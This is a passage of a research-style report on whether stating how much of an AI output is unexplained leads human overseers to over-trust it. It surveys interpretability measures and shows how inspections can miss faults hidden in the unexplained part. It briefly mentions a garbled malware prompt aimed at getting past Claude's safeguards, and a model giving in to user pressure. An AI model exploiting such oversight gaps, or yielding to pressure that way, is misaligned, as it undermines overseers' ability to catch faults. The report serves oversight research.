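# Does stating how much of an AI output is unexplained make human overseers trust it too much?

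## The question and what would count as too much trust

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of why the system produced it: which inputs mattered, what internal steps led to the answer, or what rule the system seems to follow. People responsible for what AI systems do, such as loan officers, doctors and safety engineers, use explanations to decide whether to accept an output, question it or stop the system. Explanations are almost never complete, but some methods let a developer measure how incomplete one is by comparing it with what the model computes. The developer can then print the result beside the explanation as a percentage. It is not yet known whether that percentage helps readers or falsely reassures them. No known experiment has shown people the same explanation with and without the figure, so any answer has to rely on related evidence.

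Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess business loans, and the system recommends lending £200,000 to a small haulage firm. Beside the recommendation, a loan officer sees a chart that attributes most of the score to the firm's cash flow, debts and payment record, with "20% unexplained" written underneath. The officer checks the explained part, finds nothing odd, and must now approve or reject the recommendation. In this report, the officer is the overseer and the 20% is the remainder, which is the share of an output or behaviour that the explanation does not account for. It is a stated remainder because the officer can see the figure.

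The 20% is a share of the score, not a one-in-five chance that the recommendation is wrong. If the firm forged its accounts, the explanation could cover 100% of the score, correctly showing that cash flow drove it, and the loan would still be bad. The unexplained 20% might also consist of many small, sensible considerations that the chart has no room for, in which case the loan would be fine.

The remainder is also not the chance that the system has a serious fault. Suppose the system raises the score of any application that comes through one particular broker, regardless of the accounts. That is a serious fault, yet most of the system's recommendations may be right, including this one, since the haulage firm applied directly. An officer deciding a single loan mostly cares whether the answer is wrong, but the fault matters more when a system handles thousands of loans or acts without waiting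 for anyone's approval, because it will repeat.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study automation distinguish trust in a machine from reliance on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which here means the officer approving what the system recommends. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock may approve recommendations without trusting the system much.

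Reliance can go wrong in both directions. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also recall paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of what the controllers could have given them. For a single answer there are four possibilities:

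| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), in a discussion of lawyers who use AI, points out that two rates sum up the table: how often people accept right answers and how often they catch wrong ones. One rate alone means little, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every wrong answer.

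An officer who decides to lend before seeing the system agree has not really relied on it, so most experimenters have people answer alone before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that when teams answered questions with AI help, those that were right at first were misled by wrong advice 1.7% of the time, and teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from right advice.

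Ratings of trust are easier to collect than such counts, but they are a poor substitute. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI system's judgements of skin lesions for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The three ratings correlated at between .87 and .93, so participants hardly distinguished between them. What people report can also differ from what they do. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered trust ratings by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. It did not reliably reduce their conviction that they were right, and it did not make them more willing to resolve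 the conflict. Stating the unexplained remainder would achieve very little if it only lowered trust ratings.

### Calibration without discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between a person's average confidence in a system and how often the system is right. Discrimination is the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measure both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For calibration, they group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For discrimination, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the person had more confidence in the right answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.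 People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' own internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

A caveat can improve the officer's calibration without changing how well the officer can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose the bank's system is right about 70 of every 100 recommendations, and the officer feels 90% confident in each. If the bank adds the same caveat to every recommendation and the officer's confidence in each drops to 70%, the officer is perfectly calibrated but still doesn't know which 30 are wrong.

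Suppose also that the officer approves recommendations at the same rate as the confidence, choosing which ones more or less at random. Before the caveat, the officer approves 63 of the 70 right recommendations and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. Afterwards, the officer approves 49 and 21. Over-reliance has fallen by more than a fifth, but the officer's correct decisions have also fallen, from 66 in 100 (63 approvals and 3 rejections) to 58 (49 and 9), because the caveat prevented 14 correct approvals and only 6 wrong ones.

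*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a similar result. Its 400 participants answered reasoning questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then with advice from the language model GPT-4o. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a fixed reminder to verify it, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left for them to work out. The researchers divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice that they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people follow advice regardless of its quality, and the imaginary officer scores 1 both before and after the caveat. The interventions generally reduced reliance on both good and bad advice, but the fixed reminder significantly raised the ratio on the reasoning questions. No intervention did so on the bean estimates.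 This may be because people can reread an argument and find its flaw, but can't count the beans they can't see. If so, a caveat helps overseers tell good advice from bad only when they have some way to check it.

Language models that can't reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones also lose valid answers when they try to avoid errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to discard over half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. An overseer who responds to an unexplained remainder by being warier of every output similarly rejects valid ones.

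### A benchmark for "too much"

The table above is based on how things turned out, which is not quite fair to the overseer. An officer who approves a system with a 3% chance of a fault may have decided well even if the fault occurs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make this objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They note that the definition gives odd results. When a person with AI help does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet a count of the errors often shows that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which the definition classes as relying too much.

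Their remedy is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. The level of reliance is the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with the person's own judgement, and the right level is the ideal decision-maker's. Part of the shortfall between the person's results and the ideal comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the rest comes from following it in the wrong cases, which is a failure of discrimination.

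The same approach gives a standard for the loan officer, or for anyone who inspects the explained part of a system and finds it clean. Suppose that 10% of systems of this type have a serious fault. The explanation covers 80% of the system's behaviour. Inspection finds 90% of the faults that lie in the explained part, finds none of those in the remainder, and never raises a false alarm. Let r be the proportion of faults that lie in the remainder. A faulty system passes inspection if its fault is in the remainder (probability r) or if the inspector misses it in the explained part (probability 0.1 × (1 − r)), which adds up to 0.1 + 0.9r. By Bayes' rule,

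P(fault after a clean inspection) = 0.10 × (0.1 + 0.9r) / [0.90 + 0.10 × (0.1 + 0.9r)].

It is easier to follow with 1,000 systems, of which 100 are faulty. If faults lie in proportion to coverage, 80 of them are in the explained part, where inspection catches 72. The other 28 faulty systems pass along with the 900 sound ones, and 28 out of 928 is 3.0%. The same sum for other values of r gives:

| Where the faults lie | Faulty systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance of a fault after a clean inspection |
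|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (20% in the remainder) | 28 | 928 | 3.0% |
| Half in the remainder | 55 | 955 | 5.8% |
| Nine in ten in the remainder | 91 | 991 | 9.2% |

Every row has the same stated remainder and the same clean inspection, but the inspection removes more than two-thirds of the original risk in the first row and almost none in the last. Where the faults lie can matter more than the size of the remainder. A system with 40% unexplained and faults spread in proportion has a 4.9% risk after inspection, which is lower than the risk for a system with 20% unexplained and half its faults in that part.

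There is reason to doubt that faults are spread across the explained and unexplained parts in proportion to their size, because developers repair the faults they can see. Suppose the developer has already inspected the 1,000 systems with the same method and repaired the 72 faults it caught. Of the 28 faults left, 20 (71%) are in the unexplained remainder, which the method does not reach, even though nobody has hidden anything. More inspection with the same method would also soon stop helping. Even if it found every fault left in the explained part and the developer repaired them all, 20 of the 1,000 systems, or 2%, would still be faulty.

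Whether these differences should change a decision depends on the stakes. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes community health workers for whom one kind of error is much worse than the other. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on training and colleagues, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Suppose that approving a faulty system does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The officer should then approve only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. That means approving in the first row of the table and rejecting in the other two, even though the evidence looks the same to the officer in all three.

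An overseer trusts a system too much when their belief that it is sound exceeds what the evidence supports. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for calibrating trust while people use a system, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. It counts the difference as over-trust once it passes a threshold, which designers should set lower where the risk is higher. An officer who is 97% sure that the system has no serious fault, when nine faults in ten lie in the unexplained remainder, is about 6 percentage points too sure. That excess might be tolerable for small loans but not for a system that controls a power station.

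How the number should affect trust depends on what the overseer would have assumed without it. An officer who took the explanation to be complete would put the chance of a fault at 1.1% after a clean inspection, and should become more worried on seeing "20% unexplained". One who had guessed that 60% was unexplained, and that this part held the same share of the faults, would have put the chance at 6.6%, and could reasonably become less worried. The number is therefore best judged by whether it brings the overseer closer to the benchmark, since trust can rise without false reassurance and fall without becoming more accurate.

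### Two hypotheses

On the first hypothesis, the figure works as a warning. An explanation with no figure is easy to mistake for a complete one, and a label of "20% unexplained" makes that hard to do. The figure may also show the officer where to look. An officer who sees 5% on one application and 60% on the next has a reason to spend more time on the second, and may ask for documents that bear on whatever the chart leaves out. But the figure can improve discrimination between right and wrong recommendations only if the unexplained share is larger where the system is more often wrong, or if the warning prompts checks that bring in new evidence. If every recommendation shows 20% and the officer does nothing about it, the figure can only change average confidence, as in the example of the 100 loans.

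Evidence from ordinary chatbot use faintly supports the warning hypothesis. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that the user asked for evidence or confirmation, rather than carrying on, were about 10% higher, and the odds that the user disputed the answer were about 4% higher. These associations are small and observational, and uncertain answers may occur on topics that people would have questioned anyway. Verbal hedges are also very different from a measurement of how much of an output is unexplained.

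The rival hypothesis is that the number reassures overseers, for three reasons. Volunteering a weakness makes a developer look honest. Putting a figure on it also makes the developer look competent, since someone who can measure what they don't understand seems likely to understand the rest well. Finally, a figure makes the gap look bounded. "Part of this is unexplained" leaves the size of the problem open, whereas "20% unexplained" can lead overseers to assume that the other 80% is in order, even though explaining that part is not the same as checking it, and checking does not catch every fault. An officer who reasons this way will treat the risk as if faults were spread in proportion, which is the most reassuring row in the table above.

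*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) provides thin evidence that a disclaimer can raise trust by seeming honest. In this survey, 52 people rated short pieces of advice with and without disclaimers. Some read the disclaimers on AI content as a sign of honesty or self-awareness, and one said that this increased their confidence. The ratings are weak evidence because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.26 given by people who saw one in a banner at the top. The survey shows that the reaction exists, but not how common it is.

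There is better evidence that precision makes a source look competent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments in which people took more precise answers as a sign of confidence and preferred advisers who guessed a price of, say, $63 to advisers who guessed $60. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) add that people rely more on precise figures only when they have no reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or good faith. By that reasoning, "19.7% unexplained" should reassure overseers more than "about a fifth", but not if they distrust the developer.

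Admitting ignorance does not always make a source look less expert. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score high on a test of reflective thinking tend to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation itself seems certain. It also reports that forecasters look more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. This complicates the warning hypothesis, because overseers need a remainder that varies from case to case to tell good answers from bad, and that variation may also make the AI look more expert.

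Disclosure can also reduce trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less as a result. Disclosing AI use differs from disclosing how much of a system one cannot explain, and Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a sense that the work was less legitimate. But the result counts against any general rule that openness earns trust.

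Both hypotheses could be true at once. The same officer might rate the system lower on a questionnaire and then spend less time on the file, satisfied that someone has measured the problem. Overseers' behaviour would distinguish the two hypotheses. If the number worked as a warning, overseers would reject more wrong answers without rejecting right ones at the same rate, and would look hardest where the unexplained share is largest. If it reassured them, they would check less, or approve more, than the benchmark allows.

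However, some extra trust in a candid source is reasonable. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, a condition that *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes from earlier research on automation, and candour can be a sign of trustworthiness. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, with serious faults in 5% of their systems, and half are careless, with faults in 15%, so that the overall rate is still 10%. If 80% of the careful developers and 40% of the careless ones publish a remainder, then two-thirds of the systems with a published remainder come from careful developers, and the fault rate among those with a published remainder is 8.3%. The chance of a fault after a clean inspection is then 2.5% rather than 3.0% if faults lie in proportion, and 7.6% rather than 9.2% if nine in ten are in the remainder. The officer is therefore right to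 trust a candid developer a little more, though on these numbers knowing that a developer is candid is much less useful than knowing where the faults lie. Candour stops being useful evidence once a law requires every developer to publish the figure, because careless developers will then publish it too.

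## How the unexplained part of an AI output is measured

The unexplained part of an output is always a share of some quantity that developers choose. The loan officer's "20% unexplained" might be a share of the variation in scores across similar applications, the gap between this firm's score and the average one, the activity inside the network, or the influence that runs through a diagram of the network's steps. One set of tools for explaining a language model leaves 10% unexplained on one measure and 38% on another, and neither figure is a mistake.

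### Fit to a simpler model

One approach is to imitate the system with a formula that people can read, then check how closely the imitation matches. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does this around a single decision. For the haulage firm, the software would make up perhaps 1,000 variants of the application by changing its figures, run each one through the bank's system, and give more weight to the variants closest to the real application. It would then fit a short linear formula to the scores, such as 0.4 points for every £1,000 of cash flow, minus 0.2 points for every £1,000 of debt. Let f(z) be the system's score for variant z, g(z) the formula's score, w(z) the weight and f̄ the weighted average of the system's scores. The usual measure of fit is

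R² = 1 − Σ w(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ w(z)[f(z) − f̄]²

and the remainder is 1 − R². A remainder of 20% means that the formula misses a fifth of the variation in scores among the variants. It doesn't tell the officer how far the formula is from the system's score for the haulage firm itself.

The remainder also depends on how much the variants differ from the real application. Suppose the score rises steadily with cash flow, except that it drops by 30 points when cash flow falls below £40,000 a year, and the firm has £50,000. If every variant is within £5,000 of the firm's figure, a straight line fits perfectly and the remainder is zero. If the variants range £30,000 either way, a straight line can't fit the drop and the remainder rises sharply, although the system and the firm are unchanged. The explanation with the lower remainder is less useful here because it leaves out a large drop in the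 score close to the firm's current cash flow.

The same idea works for a whole system. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) defines fidelity as 1 minus the average disagreement between explanation and system across the cases the system is likely to meet. For yes-or-no decisions, the remainder is the share of cases in which the explanation gives a different answer from the system. This measure can make a useless explanation look good. If the bank approves 95% of applications, the rule "approve everyone" has a remainder of only 5%, even though it explains none of the refusals.

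### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to an AI system, they divide the output among the inputs. Let f(S) be the system's expected score when it knows only the inputs in the set S, and let d be the number of inputs. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (d − |S|)! / d!] × [f(S) − f(S without i)],

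where the sum runs over every set S that contains i. In words, it is the average change in the score when input i becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

Suppose the average firm scores 50. Knowing only the haulage firm's cash flow raises the score to 70, knowing only its payment record raises it to 60, and knowing both raises it to 90. Cash flow adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 25. The payment record adds 10 or 20, so its contribution is 15. Together they contribute 40, the difference between 50 and 90.

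For any system, Shapley values add up to the difference between the average score and the actual one. Whatever the order, the steps lead from the first score to the second, so they add up to that difference, and so does their average. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) calls this property local accuracy and proves that Shapley values are the only explanation with this and a few other desirable properties. The unexplained remainder is therefore always zero. A developer who printed "0% unexplained" under a complete Shapley chart would be telling the truth, but the figure would be the same for a good system, a broken one and one that scored firms at random.

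A zero remainder does not establish which inputs mattered. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) distinguishes two ways to fill in inputs whose values are not yet known. One uses whatever the known inputs imply about them, and the other draws them from the general population regardless. For example, the bank's system might use turnover from bank records and ignore turnover from tax returns, even though the two figures are always identical. The first method gives each half the credit, since either one reveals the other, while the second gives the tax returns none. The remainder is zero under both methods. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports cases in which an irrelevant input received a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. It counts an input as irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the decision.

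A Shapley chart can still have a nonzero remainder if it has no room for every input. A bank that shows contributions adding up to 32 of the 40 points could label the rest "20% unexplained". This differs from a remainder that nobody can explain, because the bank has already calculated the other 8 points and could print them on request.

### Reconstruction error

The methods so far don't look inside the system. Researchers who study the inside of language models use other measures. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one recognisable concept. A transcoder does the same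 for a calculation, using a few features to predict the output of one of the model's multilayer perceptrons (the blocks that process each token separately) from its input.

The prediction is never perfect. If y is the true output, ŷ the reconstruction and ȳ the average output, the fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²,

where the double bars denote the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. Because the formula squares the lengths, the figure looks smaller than the error would on an ordinary scale. At an FVU of 25%, the error is typically half as long as the variation it is measured against.

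In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature at one layer can help reconstruct all later layers. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and left a normalised error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and left a normalised error of 21.7%.

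Those are errors in the activations, and errors in the output can be much larger. When the researchers replaced all of the 18-layer model's perceptrons with the transcoder at once, the most likely next token matched the real model's on only half of the test prompts, because errors in early layers compound in later ones. The prompts were fairly hard because they included only tokens that the real model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But a developer could honestly describe this transcoder as leaving either 11.5% or 50% unexplained.

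An average also may not show where the error lies. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and reached an average FVU of 27%. In a version with the same number of active features in every layer, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. If a fault were in the middle layers, the average would overstate how well the transcoders covered it.

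The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) depends partly on the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the dictionary size cut the FVU by about 11%, for example from 27% to 24%, and that doubling the number of active features cut it by about 9%. If the first trend continued well beyond the range they tested, halving the FVU would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. Activating more features also gives the overseer more to read.

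### Error nodes and the two graph scores

An attribution graph traces how a model reached one output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on that prompt and the output's logit, the number that determines how likely the model is to produce a particular token. Links represent the direct effect of one node on another. Because transcoders make errors, Ameisen and colleagues add an error node wherever an error occurs, to supply exactly what the transcoder missed. With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs, and nobody can interpret them.

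To measure how much the graph relies on them, the researchers ignore the signs of the links and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the links along it, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all the paths between them. If the matrix A holds the scaled links, the influences are

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

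Two scores follow from this, and Zhuo and colleagues give exact definitions of both. The replacement score is the influence that reaches the logit from the prompt without starting at an error node:

Replacement = Σ B(logit, e), summed over the prompt's tokens e.

The completeness score is more forgiving. For each node v, let f(v) be the share of its direct input that comes from anything other than error nodes. Then

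Completeness = Σ B(logit, v) f(v) / Σ B(logit, v),

where the logit itself counts with a weight of 1.

In a simple example, the prompt feeds an early feature, which feeds a later feature, which feeds the logit. The logit gets 10% of its input from error nodes, the later feature gets 20%, and the early feature gets 30%.

| Node | Share of input explained | Weight (influence on the logit) | Weight × share |
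|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| Later feature | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| Early feature | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.504 |
| Total | | 2.62 | 2.124 |

The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.504. The completeness score is 2.124 / 2.62, or 0.81. So the graph is 50% unexplained by the first score and 19% unexplained by the second. Leaving the logit out of the completeness average would also change the result, raising the unexplained share from 19% to 24%.

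The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows with the length of the chain. If ten nodes in a row each take 10% of their input from error nodes, completeness is still 0.90 but replacement falls to 0.35. Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of two graphs for one prompt shows the same pattern. A graph built from cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to need longer paths, scored 0.78 and 0.37, so the unexplained part was 2 points larger by completeness and 24 points larger by replacement.

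Zhuo and colleagues scored four kinds of transcoder for the same model, using 100 prompts for the graph scores. Subtracting each score from 100% gives these remainders:

| Transcoder | Active features per token | FVU | 100% − replacement | 100% − completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.1% | 10.3% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 42.3% | 10.6% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 42.2% | 11.1% |
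| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% |

The researchers' own method, in the last row, does best on every measure, but its unexplained remainder is 10%, 27% or 38%, depending on the measure. The order of the other methods also depends on the measure. JumpReLU is the worst of the four by FVU and the second best by replacement, which the researchers attribute to its larger number of active features. If the loan officer used these remainders in the earlier calculation and assumed that the unexplained part contains faults in proportion to its size, the chance of a fault after a clean inspection would be about 2% with the completeness figure and 4.7% with the replacement figure. Neither result would be sound, because the calculation needs the share of *faults* in the unexplained part, which none of these measures provides.

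An overseer also can't tell from these averages whether the unexplained part is larger when the model is wrong, because Zhuo and colleagues kept only the prompts for which the model predicted the right token.

### Small denominators, cancelling errors and pruned graphs

A remainder can also vary from case to case for reasons of arithmetic. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced circuits in FLUX.1, a model that generates images from written prompts. Each of their graphs explains the value of one internal feature. To check a graph, they add up the contributions entering the feature and compare the total with the true value:

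δ = |total of the contributions − true value| / |true value|.

For features in the part of the model that handles the image, the contributions typically fell short of the true value by about 3 units out of 50, or 6%. If the true value had been 10, the same shortfall would have produced a δ of about 30%. δ ranged from 0.4% to 28.8% across these features, and the researchers attribute this wide range to differences in the true value, which is the denominator. An overseer who takes a high δ as a warning might be looking at a feature with a small true value and an ordinary shortfall.

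A low δ can also mislead, because error nodes are part of the total and their contribution therefore counts as explained. In the final graphs for image features, δ averaged about 12%, but error nodes supplied 30% of the feature's value, compared with only 3.5% for text features. Adding the contributions lost to cut-offs and simplification to the error nodes' share brings the unexplained share for image features to 42%. Mazur and colleagues recommend reading such a graph as accounting for roughly half of the value.

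These shares keep their plus and minus signs, which the replacement and completeness scores discard. If a feature receives +10 from readable features, +5 from one error node and −5 from another, the two errors cancel and their signed share is zero. Without signs, they supply 10 of the 20 units, or half. Both answers are defensible, because the feature has the same value it would have without the errors, but two large unexplained effects still act on it.

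The overseer is also unlikely to see the whole graph, which can have millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues prune it and count whatever they remove as unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning cut it to 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and further pruning cut it to 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The unexplained share on the label would be 13%, 30% or 42%, depending on how many nodes the reader is willing to look at. The simplified diagrams in their paper show even less, and the researchers chose not to score them, partly because the diagrams leave out steps that are necessary but uninteresting.

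### The same circuit under different tests

Before attribution graphs, researchers mostly looked for circuits, which are sets of internal components that carry out one task across many prompts. They score a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that this score depends heavily on how researchers disable the other components.

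Their main case is a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is Mary. The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name to the wrong one:

Faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, where the logit difference is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong name.

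The researchers who discovered the circuit disabled the components outside it by replacing their activity with its average over similar sentences. They reported a score of 87%, which would leave 13% unexplained. Miller and colleagues tried replacing the activity with that from a single other sentence, cutting the links between components rather than the components themselves, and intervening at every word instead of selected ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, and others gave scores above 100%, which would make the unexplained part negative.

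The faithfulness score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and by 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a faithfulness of 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, calculating percentages first also produced much higher scores. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit that matched the model on average failed to match it on many individual prompts. This is a problem for an overseer, who usually has to judge one output but would be reading a figure that describes the average.

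Some of these choices have a right answer. If researchers define a circuit by its links, they should test it by cutting links. Other choices don't, as Miller and colleagues show with tiny networks whose workings they knew in full. In one network, a link carried only information about each token's position, which is the same for every input of a given length. The link seems irrelevant when its activity is replaced with activity from another input of the same length, because nothing changes, but it seems essential when its activity is set to zero, because the calculation breaks. Whether the link belongs in the explanation depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task, and readers can't tell which was assumed from a percentage reported without a description of the test.

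Researchers can respond by reporting several measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures how far a circuit's predicted probabilities diverge from the model's, and tests separately whether the circuit is sufficient for the task and whether the model fails without it. It also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of links of the same size, and every circuit did better than all 100 of its random sets. That comparison would help an overseer, who otherwise can't tell whether 80% is better than a random set of that size would score, but it is harder to print on a label.

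### What the percentage leaves out

Some of a model's computation is in neither the explained part nor the remainder. Attention moves information from one token to another in a language model, and attribution graphs take as given which tokens it draws on. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the effects in these graphs are exact only if attention and certain scaling factors stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The missing step took place in attention, so it doesn't add to the remainder. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limitation made their graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

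The remainder might be noise, an artefact of the transcoder, or computation that matters. The evidence suggests that at least part of it is computation. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries keep reducing the error, so some of what a smaller dictionary misses must have a structure that a larger one can learn. Mazur and colleagues' transcoders for the text part of the image model made twice the error, or needed several times as many active features, when the researchers did not give them the model's current stage of image generation as an input. That extra error came from something specific that the transcoders had no way to represent.

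Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, with the words garbled to get past its safeguards. The model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes (the unexplained part), so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from, which an overseer would want to know. This mildly supports the hypothesis that the size of the unexplained part works as a warning, because it was large on a strange and risky input. However, the model behaved well here, and an overseer could not have learned that from the size of the unexplained part.

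One test is to delete the errors and see whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the errors probably didn't matter much for that behaviour, unless another part of the model compensated. If the behaviour disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the errors may have carried information the model needed, or deleting them may have pushed the network into a state it never normally enters, where later layers malfunction. Miller and colleagues note the same problem with crude ways of disabling a component, such as setting it to zero.

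The percentage also doesn't show whether another explanation would fit equally well. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead people about what a model uses, because correlated inputs can substitute for one another. A similar problem occurs inside networks, as when Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and got different graphs from different transcoders. The graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, along with Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph collapsed the chain into features at the first layer and showed no such reinforcement. If the model does use this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, however much of the influence passes through its features.

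Researchers can test a graph by changing a feature in the real model and checking whether the predicted effects follow. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got worse over later layers. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that as conversations got longer, both graph scores rose, but the graphs' links agreed less with the effects of interventions. An overseer who looked only at the unexplained part would have thought the explanations were getting better.

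The same paper shows why a convincing explanation cannot replace such checks. It traces a conversation in which a model gave in to a user's pressure and finally produced repetitive nonsense. With features averaged over each turn, the graph led back through talk of nuclear weapons and attempts to override safety rules. With features for individual tokens, it led back to chemical names and the data format JSON, which made no sense as causes. Yet across 300 other conversations, the token features ranked the effects of interventions better than the averaged features did.

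Finally, the labels on the explained part may be wrong. In an attribution graph, "explained" means only that influence passes through a feature rather than an error node. The score is the same whether the feature's label is accurate, vague or mistaken. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels unusually well when they studied addition, because they could plot a feature's activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had made many mistakes when working from ordinary examples of text. For instance, they had taken one feature to mean that a sum ends in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labelling to be much harder for subtly different kinds of refusal than for arithmetic.

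The risk of a labelling error also grows with each feature along a path, and the remainder does not include this risk. In the worked chain above, half of the influence on the logit passes from the prompt through two features. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the account of that half has a 19% chance of containing at least one error.

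## Experiments that vary or disclose the limits of an explanation

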